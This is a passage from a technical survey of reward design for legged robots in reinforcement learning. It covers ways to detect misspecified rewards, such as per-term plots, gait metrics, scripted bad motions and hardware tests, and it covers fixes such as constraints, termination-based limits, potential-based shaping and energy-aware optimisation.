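The reward has only two terms, but the Go2 controller has nine groups of cost weights and a prescribed gait. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the designer's preferences from the reward to the controller. They needed less than half a day to set up each controller with existing software. The walker controller's cost includes torso height and orientation, which the reward omits. The experiments don't test adding those two terms to the walker's reward, a simpler fix that might have worked equally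 well.

The reward also remains misspecified. In some of the Go2 runs, the gait drifted away from the controller's after extended training while the reward stayed high. Xing and colleagues had predicted this drift because, once the policy moves like the controller, the recordings add little to its own experience and nothing in the reward preserves the gait. They regard the evidence as preliminary, and suggest stopping training early or changing the proportion of recorded data over time.

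## Detecting a misspecified reward

A designer can look for a misspecified reward at any stage, from the first training curves to trials on the finished robot. The easiest checks use data that training already produces, while the most demanding require a second simulator or a physical robot, which may be damaged during testing.

### Plotting each term

The total reward is easy to misread on its own, but most training programs can log each term separately. The motionless Lite3 described earlier earns 58% of the task reward under a command of 0.5 m/s, so its total could be mistaken for that of a policy halfway through training. Separate curves would show the yaw term at its maximum of 0.5 and the velocity term stuck at 0.37.

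The reward a motionless robot would earn is a useful baseline to draw on the plot. With forward commands spread evenly between −1 and 1 m/s, a velocity reward curve that levels off near the 0.44 calculated earlier suggests that the robot isn't walking. Plotting slow and fast commands separately makes this clearer. Some software logs reward sums over whole episodes, which grow just because the robot stays up longer, so they should be divided by the number of steps.

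A flat curve near the maximum is ambiguous. The robot may have learned what the term asks for, or the term may hardly be able to change. van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, trained the humanoid Digit with a reward that includes the torque term

$$0.02\,\exp(-0.02\,\bar\tau)$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the average motor torque as a share of the maximum. Since $\bar\tau$ lies between 0 and 1, the exponential lies between 0.98 and 1. If the printed formula is right, running every motor at full torque reduces the reward by only 0.0004 per step. A plot of this term would look excellent whatever the robot did.

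Plots of individual reward terms also can't show anything the reward leaves out. The quadruped that pulls itself along with its front legs, for example, would have a perfect tracking curve.

### Measurements outside the reward

An independent metric can fill that gap. The simulator already computes the positions, speeds and contact forces, so most metrics take only a few lines of code. The table lists five that suit legged robots.

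| Metric | How to calculate it | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact pattern | share of each stride that each foot spends on the ground, and the order of landings | hopping, a leg held up, a foot that never lifts | a foot that skims just above the floor |
| Slip | distance each foot slides under load, per metre travelled | dragged feet | the same skimming foot |
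| Symmetry | difference between left and right joint motion, after correcting for their timing | limping, one neglected leg | two hind legs that drag alike |
| Peak force | largest force on a foot, divided by the robot's weight | stomping, dropping onto each stair | gentle shuffling |
| Cost of transport | energy per unit of weight and distance | thrashing, and crouching if the energy includes motor heat | an odd gait that happens to be efficient |

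Slip is the easiest to interpret, because a planted foot scores about 0 and a foot dragged all the way scores about 1. The others need a reference, such as a hand-tuned controller walking at the same speed. Peak force also depends heavily on how the simulator models contact, so values from different simulators aren't comparable.

van Marum and colleagues' early experiments show why the contact pattern is worth recording. They began with terms for velocity, heading and trunk tilt only, and Digit learned to follow its commands by hopping on both feet. Several changes each produced walking instead, including a reward for trunk height, a gait clock and different exploration noise. Noise isn't part of the reward, so the original terms evidently allowed walking as well as hopping and didn't reliably select either.

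In one paper, researchers settled on a reward for having exactly one foot on the ground at some moment in the last 0.2 seconds. The robot then stepped too often until they added an air-time term. They suggest that rapid stepping is a local optimum, but the formula also permits it, since lifting one foot for an instant every 0.2 seconds earns the contact reward in full. Step frequency would be a useful addition to their five metrics.

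Once a metric enters the reward, it is no longer an independent check on the policy. If a designer penalises slip, for example, the policy may learn to skim its feet just above the floor, which brings measured slip close to zero but barely improves the gait. Measuring foot clearance would still reveal the problem, as long as it isn't also part of the reward.

### An alarm that misfired on locomotion

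A program can automatically compare the reward with an independent measure. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, built such a program for a system in which a language model writes a reward and revises it after a short training run. Their program warns of possible reward hacking if the mean reward exceeds 0.5 while the agent completes its task in fewer than 20% of episodes.

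This makes sense when the task has a clear end. In one grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, a generated reward paid 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles collecting it and reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also tried the system on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Neither task has a success flag, so the measured success rate presumably stays at zero, and any policy that earns more than 0.5 triggers the alarm. Hopper's returns are in the hundreds. The system therefore prompted the language model to repair rewards that may have been sound, and Wang and colleagues report that these false alarms systematically degraded the model's feedback.

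They replaced the success rule with one based on the trend in the return. The table gives the average returns and their standard deviations, over six training runs for the revised rewards and ten for the others.

| Reward | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 1,864 ± 749 | 453 ± 104 |
| Language model, first draft | 2,190 ± 405 | 485 ± 101 |
| Language model, revised using the return trend | 2,215 ± 485 | 472 ± 112 |
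| Written by hand | 2,287 ± 497 | 462 ± 163 |

The correction removed the cause of the false alarms, but revising the reward still made no clear difference on either task. The revisions used up to 600 extra training episodes. Training Hopper on its standard reward for the same total of 1,600 episodes produced a return of 882, so longer training helped far more than revising the reward.

The return trend also can't detect reward hacking, because the return is calculated from the same reward that is being checked. Irpan described a HalfCheetah whose return rose as it learned to slide along on its back.

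A working alarm for walking would need a success flag built from independent metrics. An episode might count as a success if the robot covers 80% of the commanded distance, touches the ground only with its feet and slides each foot less than 10 cm per metre. These thresholds are illustrative and would need calibration for each robot. The alarm could do harm even with a well-defined success flag. On another grid-world task, average success rose from 71% to 100% when Wang and colleagues switched the alarm off, although that comparison used only three runs per setting.

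### Watching the robot

Watching videos can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which introduces the BIRD benchmark, tested how well people's judgements of videos agree with benchmark scores. Without knowing which method had produced each clip, two of its authors watched 257 clips of simulated robots from 22 tasks. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and how natural its motion looked, each on a five-point scale. The table shows how closely their completion ratings followed the benchmark scores. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and the scores gave the same order.

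| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, a robot arm moving objects | 79 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo, simple bodies such as HalfCheetah | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax, a robot arm caring for a patient | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench, walking and crawling | 67 | 0.26 |

The correlation for humanoids may be low because speed is hard to estimate when a robot lurches about, or because the benchmark gives credit for motion that people don't regard as walking. The average scores point to the second explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the benchmark gave the humanoid clips 0.33 on average and the raters gave them 0.10. Because so many ratings are near the bottom of the scale, small differences between them also have a large effect on the correlation, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.47.

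The two raters agreed less about naturalness (correlation 0.54) than about completion (0.83) on the clips they both saw. Humanoids were an exception, since 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident in all 73. People can apparently recognise a terrible gait at once but find it harder to rank two passable ones.

The raters gave nearly every humanoid clip the lowest rating, including those with low rewards, so the earlier result that all nine policies with a high benchmark reward looked unnatural is what one would expect even if the reward had no connection with naturalness. The policies had also trained on rewards written by language models, with the benchmark's own reward used at most to choose between them. Training directly on the benchmark's reward might produce different gaits.

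The study had only two raters, both of whom knew its purpose, and it used only two tasks from HumanoidBench. Other people might grade decent gaits differently, but few would call these policies' gaits natural.

BIRD also tested a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text, as a judge. On policies with high benchmark scores, its completion ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, almost double its error elsewhere. The human raters' error stayed near 0.23 at every level of benchmark score. Both errors are measured against the benchmark, so a judge who rightly marks down a flailing humanoid counts as wrong, but this affects people and the model alike and doesn't explain why the model did worse. An automated search that relies on such a judge gets its least reliable feedback when its policies become good.

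Too few images may be part of the problem. In BIRD's reward searches, the model receives 20 frames spread evenly over an episode. If the episode lasts the full 1,000 control steps, that is one frame every 50 steps, or one per second at a typical control rate of 50 Hz. A humanoid walking at 1 m/s with half-metre steps takes two steps between frames, so the images can't show whether it is stepping, hopping or shuffling.

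Giving a visual judge more frames still wouldn't show it the forces involved. In one of BIRD's clips, a robot arm scratching a patient's itch earned a high benchmark reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 N, enough to cause severe pain. Some camera angles also hid the outcome of the task, but the model scored those clips anyway, and people found the problem only when they looked at the clips. The paper recommends giving visual judges the measurements that a task depends on, such as the robot's speed.

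### Scoring wrong motions on purpose

The comparison of returns described earlier also works with a scripted bad gait, so a designer doesn't have to wait for training to produce one. A sequence of positions is enough to compute the reward terms for speed and posture, but computing those for torque and contact force requires a motion that the simulated robot can carry out.

The walking reward in *HumanoidBench* (2024) is a good subject for this test because it is a product rather than a sum:

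$$r = \underbrace{h \cdot u}_{\text{posture}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{s}_{\text{speed}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{e}_{\text{effort}}$$

The factor $h$ is 1 when the head is at least 1.65 m above the ground, and $u$ is 1 when the torso leans less than about 26 degrees. The speed factor $s$ is 1 at any forward speed of 1 m/s or more. Outside these ranges each factor declines along a smooth curve. The effort factor is

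$$e = 0.2\,\Big(4 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\Big)$$

where $c_i$ is 1 when motor $i$ receives no input and falls towards 0 as the input grows. However hard the robot works its motors, $e$ can't drop below 0.8. If the inputs are the benchmark's normalised actions, which lie between −1 and 1, it can't even drop below 0.995.

The next table applies the formula to several motions, with the default curve of the software package that supplies these factors.

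| Motion | Speed factor | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk at 1 m/s | 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| The same speed and posture with flailing arms | 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Sprint at 3 m/s | 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Walk at 1 m/s with the head 20 cm too low | 1 | 0.47 to 0.58 |
| Standing still | 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.1 |
| Hopping backwards at 1 m/s | 0.0001 | almost 0 |

Multiplying the factors works well against standing still and crouching, because one low factor lowers the whole reward. But flailing affects only the effort factor. A humanoid that keeps its head up and moves fast enough earns at least 800 over a full episode of 1,000 steps even if it flails, and 700 counts as success. Sprinting earns full reward even though the stated goal is a speed close to 1 m/s.

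In BIRD, the two scripted motions, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, earned about as much reward as the nine high-scoring policies. The paper doesn't explain how either motion satisfied the speed term.

Rocking is easy to explain if they scripted it for the crawling task, whose reward is mostly a sum:

$$r = \text{in tunnel} \times (0.1\,e + 0.25\,\text{height} + 0.25\,\text{orientation} + 0.4\,s)$$

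A robot that holds the crawling posture inside the tunnel without moving earns at least 0.62 per step, or 620 per episode. BIRD's 75% mark appears to mean 75% of the success threshold of 700, or 525. If so, the robot passes without moving forward.

The hop is harder to explain. The published definition of the speed factor uses velocity in the robot's own frame, so hopping backwards counts as negative and earns almost nothing. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark's code measures speed along a fixed axis of the simulated world. A robot that turned round and hopped backwards along that axis would then get full credit for speed. Scripted motions are a good way to expose such discrepancies between a formula and its code.

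The choice of wrong motion used to test a reward matters, because almost any reward scores expert behaviour above random movement. BIRD describes a check, added during development on robot-arm tasks, that each new reward scored an expert higher than a random policy. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates. A useful test motion has to fail in a plausible way, such as a steady crouch or dragged hind legs.

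### Scoring a policy's own mistakes

An existing policy can also supply the wrong motions. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) develops a check of this kind for robot arms whose reward is computed by a network from camera images. One task was to open the middle of several drawers. After training on a reward network called Robometer, the arm opened the correct drawer more often (up 10.2 percentage points), but it also opened a wrong drawer more often (up 10.9 points). Tracking only the success rate would have missed the second increase.

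Their check has four steps:

1. Run the initial policy several hundred times.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the proposed reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object runs score higher on average than the runs they compete with.

The last step follows from a standard result about training with a penalty, of weight $\beta$, for departing from the initial policy. If $p(c)$ is the share of runs with outcome $c$ and $r$ is the reward of a run, then for weak optimisation

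$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all runs, even if it scores no higher than success. On the drawer task, most failures achieved little and scored low, so the right and the wrong drawer both scored above average and became more common.

In the second task, the arm had to stack a particular cube, but it chose between two cubes by position. A wrong stack could only take the place of a correct one, so Luo and colleagues compared those two outcomes directly. The table gives four of their nine studies. The "re-rendered" reward rescores each run using images with the objects not named in the instruction returned to their original places.

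| Task and reward | Mean reward, wrong object | Mean reward, competing runs | Predicted change in wrong-object runs | Share before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | no increase | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | no increase | 20% → 0% |

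Luo and colleagues' prediction held in all nine studies, and in seven of them they had made it before training. On the drawer task with the re-rendered reward, wrong-object runs rose no more than under a reward based on true task completion. The check takes 120 to 512 runs, while training once takes 5,040. When the check flags a reward, gentler training only slows the growth of the wrong behaviour.

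Luo and colleagues tested only these two manipulation tasks, and a version for walking would need several changes. An untrained walker mostly falls over, so its runs contain no dragging or crouching to score. The runs would have to come from partly trained policies, preferably with different random seeds. The designer could label them by contact pattern, slip and trunk height, provided the thresholds were fixed in advance. Each comparison would also have to use a single velocity command, because a robot that drags its feet under an easy command may outscore a robot that trots under a hard command. The score should be the return of the whole episode, because a fall loses the robot any future reward.

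Suppose a half-trained Lite3 receives a command of 0.5 m/s. It stands still in 60% of runs, trots in 20%, and drags its hind legs in 20%. With σ = 0.25, standing earns 0.87 per step, trotting earns 1.42 if the trunk bobs at 0.2 m/s, and dragging earns 1.45 if the trunk stays steady. The average across runs is 1.10 per step, so the check flags the reward.

Suppose the designer makes the slip penalty six times as heavy, which lowers the reward for dragging to 1.20. Trotting is now clearly better, but the check still flags the reward because dragging scores above the average of 1.05. The warning is correct at first, since dragging should become more common as the robot stands still less often. Once the robot no longer stands still and splits its runs evenly between trotting and dragging, the average is 1.31, and dragging should decline.

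Luo and colleagues fine-tuned policies that could already do the task, whereas a walking policy is often trained from scratch over thousands of updates. The check would be more informative for walking if the designer repeated it on successive versions of the policy. The check also can't detect a gait that appears in none of the runs.

### Changing the simulator

Running the trained policy in a second simulator, or with different friction and contact settings, can expose motions that depend on one simulator's physics, and it requires no new training. Passing this test doesn't show that the reward is well specified. If a robot drags its hind legs because the reward doesn't penalise dragging, it will probably do so in every simulator.

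Varying a setting gradually reveals more than changing it once. For example, a 12 kg quadruped that rests a fifth of its weight on its dragged hind feet would lose 7 J per metre to friction on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, and 19 J per metre at 0.8. For comparison, the A1's learned trot used 41 J per metre in total. The dragging robot might therefore slow down and use more energy as friction rises, without falling. A test that records only falls would miss this, so it makes sense to recompute the independent metrics at each setting.

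### Testing on hardware

Trials on a real robot are the most expensive check, and researchers often publish only videos of them. Van Marum and colleagues designed five measurements that other laboratories can repeat with cheap equipment: how often the robot falls when pushed while standing, how far it drifts when turning on the spot, how accurately it turns, how fast it walks, and how much energy it uses per metre. For the pushes, a falling weight pulls on a rope tied to the robot, and a timer releases the rope after a fraction of a second. They calculate speed from the distance the robot walks in ten seconds.

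They compared three controllers on Digit: their own, a learned controller with a gait clock, and the manufacturer's. When commanded to walk at 1 m/s, their controller walked at 1.13 m/s, although it had stayed slightly below 1 m/s in simulation. The controller with the clock walked at 1.04 m/s and the manufacturer's at 0.74 m/s. The training reward would barely have penalized the overshoot, because with their kernel an error of 0.13 m/s reduces the forward-speed term by only 8%. Averaging speed over ten seconds also hides any surging.

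Both learned controllers stomped audibly and used more energy per metre than the manufacturer's controller. van Marum and colleagues suspect that the robot was constantly bracing for a push, and propose a reward that emphasizes gentle footfalls more. The reward they used had no term for contact force, and its torque term hardly varied, so softer steps barely increased the reward. The energy figure counts only mechanical work, calculated from estimated torques, and excludes motor heat.

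The push tests show how hard it is to trace a hardware failure to the reward. The controller withstood some strong sideways pushes but fell under weaker ones. Part of this pattern could be chance, because each push was tried at most five times and testing stopped at the first fall. A controller that survives 80% of pushes of a given strength withstands five in a row only about a third of the time.

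The main cause of the falls was probably the training pushes, so someone who blamed the reward might have wasted weeks adjusting its weights. The training pushes lasted 0.02 seconds at no more than 800 N, an impulse (force times duration) of at most 16 N·s. The test pushes ranged from 16 to 107 N·s, so almost all of them were stronger than any in training. van Marum and colleagues kept the reward, retrained with pushes of up to 200 N lasting up to half a second, and lengthened the time between new commands. The new controller passed every push test, including an extra one of 129 N·s.

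They couldn't measure the new controller's speed or energy use, because the robot broke during the experiments.

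## Constraints, shaping rules and automatic weighting

Designers usually fix a bad gait by increasing the weight of the relevant penalty. This often works, but the fix is fragile because the penalty is simply added to the task reward, and a large enough task reward can outweigh it.

### What changing a weight does

Suppose a robot can follow its command more closely by exceeding a joint's torque limit by $x$ N·m. Each extra newton-metre adds 0.02 to the tracking reward, and the excess incurs a squared penalty. With a tracking weight $k$ and a penalty weight $w$, the two terms are

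$$r(x) = 0.02\,k\,x - w\,x^2$$

The reward is highest at an excess of $0.01\,k/w$. With $k = 1$ and $w = 0.001$, that is 10 N·m. Doubling $w$ reduces it to 5 N·m, but no weight reduces it to zero, because a very small excess always adds more reward than the penalty removes. If the robot then walks too slowly and the designer doubles $k$, the excess returns to 10 N·m. The same happens on stairs, without any change in the weights, if extra torque adds twice as much reward there.

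A penalty proportional to $x$ can stop the excess completely, but only if its weight is larger than the reward gained from each newton-metre. A weight of 0.03 would be enough on flat ground, but on stairs, where each newton-metre gains 0.04, the robot would push the motor as hard as it could.

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim and colleagues recorded this kind of tuning round by round. A simulated quadruped rewarded only for forward speed and low torque touched the ground with its body, slid its feet and didn't trot. The researchers added a penalty for each fault in turn. The table leaves out two rounds in which a new penalty was weighted too lightly to correct the fault.

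| Change | Velocity reward | Body contact | Foot speed on the ground | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reward | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 m/s | 0.50 |
| Contact weight 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 m/s | 0.52 |
| Contact weight 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 m/s | 0.50 |
| Contact weight 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 m/s | 0.49 |
| Slip weight 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 m/s | 0.50 |
| Slip weight 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 m/s | 0.50 |
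| Slip weight cut to 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 m/s | 0.50 |
| Gait weight 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 m/s | 0.03 |

Raising the contact weight from 1 to 100 more than doubled the speed at which the feet slid. The heaviest slip penalty reduced the velocity reward by a fifth, and the gait penalty brought back some of the slip. Each result seems to come from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

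### Learning under limits

Constrained reinforcement learning separates what the robot should maximise from what it must not exceed:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

$J$ is the expected return from the task reward. Each $J_{C_k}$ is the discounted sum of a cost, such as 1 for every step in which the trunk touches the ground, and $d_k$ is the limit on that sum. The designer sets limits in physical units or as a share of time, which is easier than guessing a weight.

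The classic way to solve such a problem uses Lagrange multipliers. Each limit gets a weight $\lambda_k \ge 0$, and the policy maximises

$$J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big)$$

After each round of training, the program raises $\lambda_k$ if the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it if the policy is below the limit. In the torque example, suppose the limit on the excess is 2 N·m, or $x^2 \le 4$. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the excess that maximizes reward is 10 N·m, so $\lambda$ rises until it reaches 0.005 and the excess falls to 2 N·m. If the designer doubles the tracking weight, $\lambda$ settles at 0.01 and the excess is still 2 N·m.

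The difficulty is that the policy and the multipliers keep changing in response to each other. Kim and colleagues write that these methods depend heavily on settings such as the starting value of the multipliers and often train unstably. They used a logarithmic barrier, which maximises

$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)$$

The logarithm falls more steeply as the policy approaches a limit, so halving the remaining room doubles the push away from that limit. A constraint with plenty of room has almost no effect. An untrained policy usually breaks several limits, and the logarithm is undefined there. The program therefore temporarily moves each broken limit to just above the policy's current level and tightens it as the policy improves.

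With limits on body contact, slip and gait timing, the quadruped in the tuning example learned an acceptable trot in three rounds of tuning instead of nine. It kept a velocity reward of 0.92. Adding the gait limit still increased foot slip from 0.05 to 0.09 m/s, but this was below the limit of 0.1 m/s. Kim and colleagues tuned both methods themselves, and another engineer might have needed fewer than nine rounds.

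The full system has three reward terms and eleven constraints. It trained six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas in simulation, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. The only reward weight that changed between robots was the one on torque, although several limits had to change with the robot's size. Kim and colleagues also took a conventional twelve-term reward they had tuned for their quadruped Raibo and applied it to ANYmal C, which is about twice as heavy. ANYmal C tracked commands poorly and held its joints far from their usual angles. Under the constrained version, also tuned for Raibo, it tracked commands about as well as Raibo did.

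During about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the real Raibo's joints exceeded their angle limits 0.7% of the time, their speed limits 0.1% and their torque limits 0.2%. The allowance was 2.5% for each.

The barrier has its own setting, $t$. At ten times the chosen value, the policy exceeded the limit on unwanted trunk motion. The policy stayed well within every limit when $t$ was a tenth of the chosen value, but it tracked its commands less well.

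A policy can also meet a limit while still behaving in the way the limit was meant to prevent. The tuning example limits average slip to 0.1 m/s. A quadruped that walks at 0.8 m/s with its front feet planted and its hind feet dragging has an average foot speed of 0.4 m/s, four times the limit, but the same gait at 0.2 m/s would just meet it. The limit also lets all the feet slide at 1 m/s for a tenth of the time.

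### Constraints as Terminations

The barrier method needs extra value estimates for the costs and a modified training objective. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, change only a few lines of ordinary PPO. They convert the size of a violation into a probability $\delta$ of losing all future reward:

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

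Here $c_i^+$ is how far the robot exceeds limit $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the worst recent violation, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability allowed for that limit. The simulated robot keeps walking, whereas an ordinary termination would stop it. The algorithm only multiplies the current and all later rewards by $1-\delta$.

Suppose a joint's torque limit is 3 N·m, the robot applies 4 N·m, and the worst recent excess is 4 N·m. With $p^{\max} = 0.25$, the probability is 0.0625, so the robot loses 6.25% of its remaining reward. If it did this at every step, with steady rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, it would lose 87% of its return. Because the loss is a share of the reward, doubling the task weight doesn't make a violation more attractive.

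A violation can still increase the robot's total reward if it raises the later reward by more than 6.7%, as it would by preventing a fall. The formula also counts only the worst violation at each step. Once a joint's torque has produced a $\delta$ of 0.2, the robot can break any other limit up to the same $\delta$ without losing more reward.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light quadruped with twelve motors, under more than 60 constraints, counting each joint and foot separately. They set $p^{\max}$ to 1 for body contact and for foot forces above 50 N. For the other limits, including those on torque, joint speed and acceleration, they raised $p^{\max}$ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, much like a gradual penalty schedule. Style limits, such as a level trunk and no more than two feet on the ground while moving, applied only on flat terrain.

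In simulation on flat ground, the policy exceeded the torque limit at one or more joints 0.5% of the time and earned a tracking reward of 683. N-P3O, which adds a penalty to the training loss while a limit is broken, exceeded the torque limit 8% of the time and earned 593. Both results are averages over four training runs. The team reproduced N-P3O themselves, and it converged only after they turned two gait constraints into rewards, so the two methods were solving slightly different problems.

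Two stricter versions earned zero. One ended all future reward at any violation, and the other set $p^{\max}$ to 1 for every limit. They probably failed because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never gets any reward to learn from.

The team then tested four trained policies on Solo-12 with real obstacles, making ten attempts per policy on each obstacle. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot so that the policy received information about the surrounding terrain. One version used velocity tracking only as a reward, while another also used it as a constraint, with a tolerance of 0.2 m/s.

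| | Style limits on all terrain | Tracking as a reward | Tracking as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, facing forward | 50% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 40% | 42.5% | 85% |
| Slope | 30% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Platform about as high as the trunk | 17.5% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Time above the torque limit | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The policy with a tracking reward often did not attempt to climb the stairs sideways. With this policy, a robot that stands in front of the stairs breaks no limit and may still earn partial tracking reward. If tracking is a constraint, standing still violates it. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the policy with the tracking constraint explored riskier motions, which would also explain why it exceeded the torque limit more often.

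The first column shows how much harm a wrong limit can do. A robot must tilt its trunk to climb onto a platform, so a limit that keeps the trunk level prevents the climb. A penalty would have been less of an obstacle, because other rewards could have outweighed it.

### Potential-based shaping

Some reward terms exist only to help the robot learn, and their designer doesn't want them to affect the final gait. A result from 1999 by Ng, Harada and Russell shows how to write such terms. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, which is higher in more promising states, and adds

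$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward at each step. A robot that raises its trunk towards the target height gains reward, and one that sinks again loses it. In the discounted sum, each potential appears twice with opposite signs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

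In a long episode, $\gamma^T$ is close to zero, so the discounted shaping rewards sum to approximately $-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best. If a fall can end the episode, the potential after the fall must be set to zero, or the remaining term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ would reward some ways of falling more than others.

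In 2023, Jeon and colleagues compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid learning to run. The robot first trained on a baseline reward for tracking, effort and joint limits. The researchers then added terms for an upright trunk, a trunk height of 0.6 m and the alignment of the leg joints, either directly or as potentials. They trained ten policies with each version.

Potential-based shaping sped up learning only slightly. Its main advantage was that it was much less sensitive to the choice of weights than direct shaping. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, policies trained with potential-based shaping earned similar baseline rewards across that range. With direct shaping, heavy weights made the robot satisfy the shaping term at the expense of the baseline reward. The upright-trunk term reduced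 the baseline reward most, because a running robot has to lean into turns.

The arithmetic explains part of this. At ten times its tuned weight, the direct term for an upright trunk adds up to 50 per step, while perfect tracking adds 15. The potentials were also weaker than their theory requires. Jeon and colleagues found that the discount in the shaping term made training unstable, so they set it to 1 there but kept 0.99 in the return. The sum then no longer cancels exactly. Apart from a constant, and as long as the robot stays up, it becomes

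$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t)$$

which is equivalent to a direct reward of $0.01\,\Phi$ per step. Even ten times the tuned weight produces a bias of only 0.1 per step.

The gaits fit this explanation. The average trunk height was 0.596 m with direct shaping, almost exactly the target, and 0.639 m with potential-based shaping. The robot trained with only the baseline reward ran with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. Since the policy trained with potential-based shaping also earned slightly more baseline reward, the inward-turned gait was probably a local optimum that the shaping helped the robot avoid.

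Potential-based shaping can help when the optimiser fails to find the best policy, but it can't change which policy is best. If a reward favours dragging the hind legs, adding a potential based on the height of the hind feet won't change that, because the potential's contributions sum to exactly zero when a foot rises and comes back down. Correcting the gait requires a reward term that changes the optimum.

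### Putting the task first

Designers often add an energy penalty that they don't want the robot to satisfy by walking badly. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, state this priority as a constraint:

$$\min_\pi F(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi')$$

The goal is to find the policy that uses the least energy $F$ among those that achieve the highest possible task return $J$. The method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), comes from earlier work on rewards for exploration.

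Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains two policies side by side. One maximises the task return alone and serves as a benchmark. The other maximises $\alpha J(\pi) - F(\pi)$, where $\alpha$ is a Lagrange multiplier. If this second policy falls behind the benchmark, $\alpha$ should rise to give the task more weight. Saving energy can matter more once the policy catches up. In the paper, the update for $\alpha$ has the opposite sign, which is probably a misprint.

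Mahankali and colleagues trained a Go1 quadruped to run as fast as possible and compared EIPO with PPO at nine fixed energy weights, including zero. In simulation, EIPO reached a peak speed of 2.86 m/s, compared with 2.12 m/s for PPO without an energy penalty and 1.37 to 1.64 m/s for PPO with one. EIPO also earned more task reward than PPO when following speed commands on flat ground, though at low speeds it used more energy than PPO with a tuned penalty.

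By definition, EIPO can't outperform the best policy for the task, so PPO without an energy penalty must have missed that policy. The energy term seems to have helped EIPO search. Mahankali and colleagues suspect that the changing weight explains EIPO's advantage. EIPO also collects experience with two policies, which may give it more data in the same number of iterations.

Comparing the fixed weights doesn't isolate the effect of the energy penalty either, because the energy term includes a survival bonus of 200 before weighting. At the heaviest weight, 0.02, this bonus is worth 4 per step, while running at 1.37 m/s earns at most 1.37. A heavier energy weight therefore also greatly increased the reward lost by falling relative to the reward for speed, which may have made the robot run more cautiously.

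On the real Go1, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 m/s and was still accelerating at the end of the run. The PPO policy reached about 1.5 m/s, but it was one of the slower PPO policies in simulation. The researchers considered the fastest ones, trained without an energy penalty, unsafe to run on the robot, so the hardware test overstates the difference in speed.

Another EIPO policy, trained only on velocity tracking and energy, did about as well in simulation as PPO with a standard many-term reward. On the robot, it walked with long ground contacts at low speed and galloped at top speed, although no reward term prescribed a gait.

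The strict priority makes an error in the task reward harder to correct. If dragging the hind legs tracks the command slightly better than trotting, EIPO should choose dragging even if it takes twice the energy. In a weighted sum, the energy penalty could still make trotting score higher.

### Separate critics

PPO judges an action by its advantage, the difference between the return it leads to and the return that a critic network predicted. With one critic for the whole reward, large fluctuations in one term can drown out small but important differences in another. Several recent humanoid systems therefore train a critic for each group of terms and combine the advantages $\hat A_i$ only after normalising them:

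$$\hat A = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{\hat A_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

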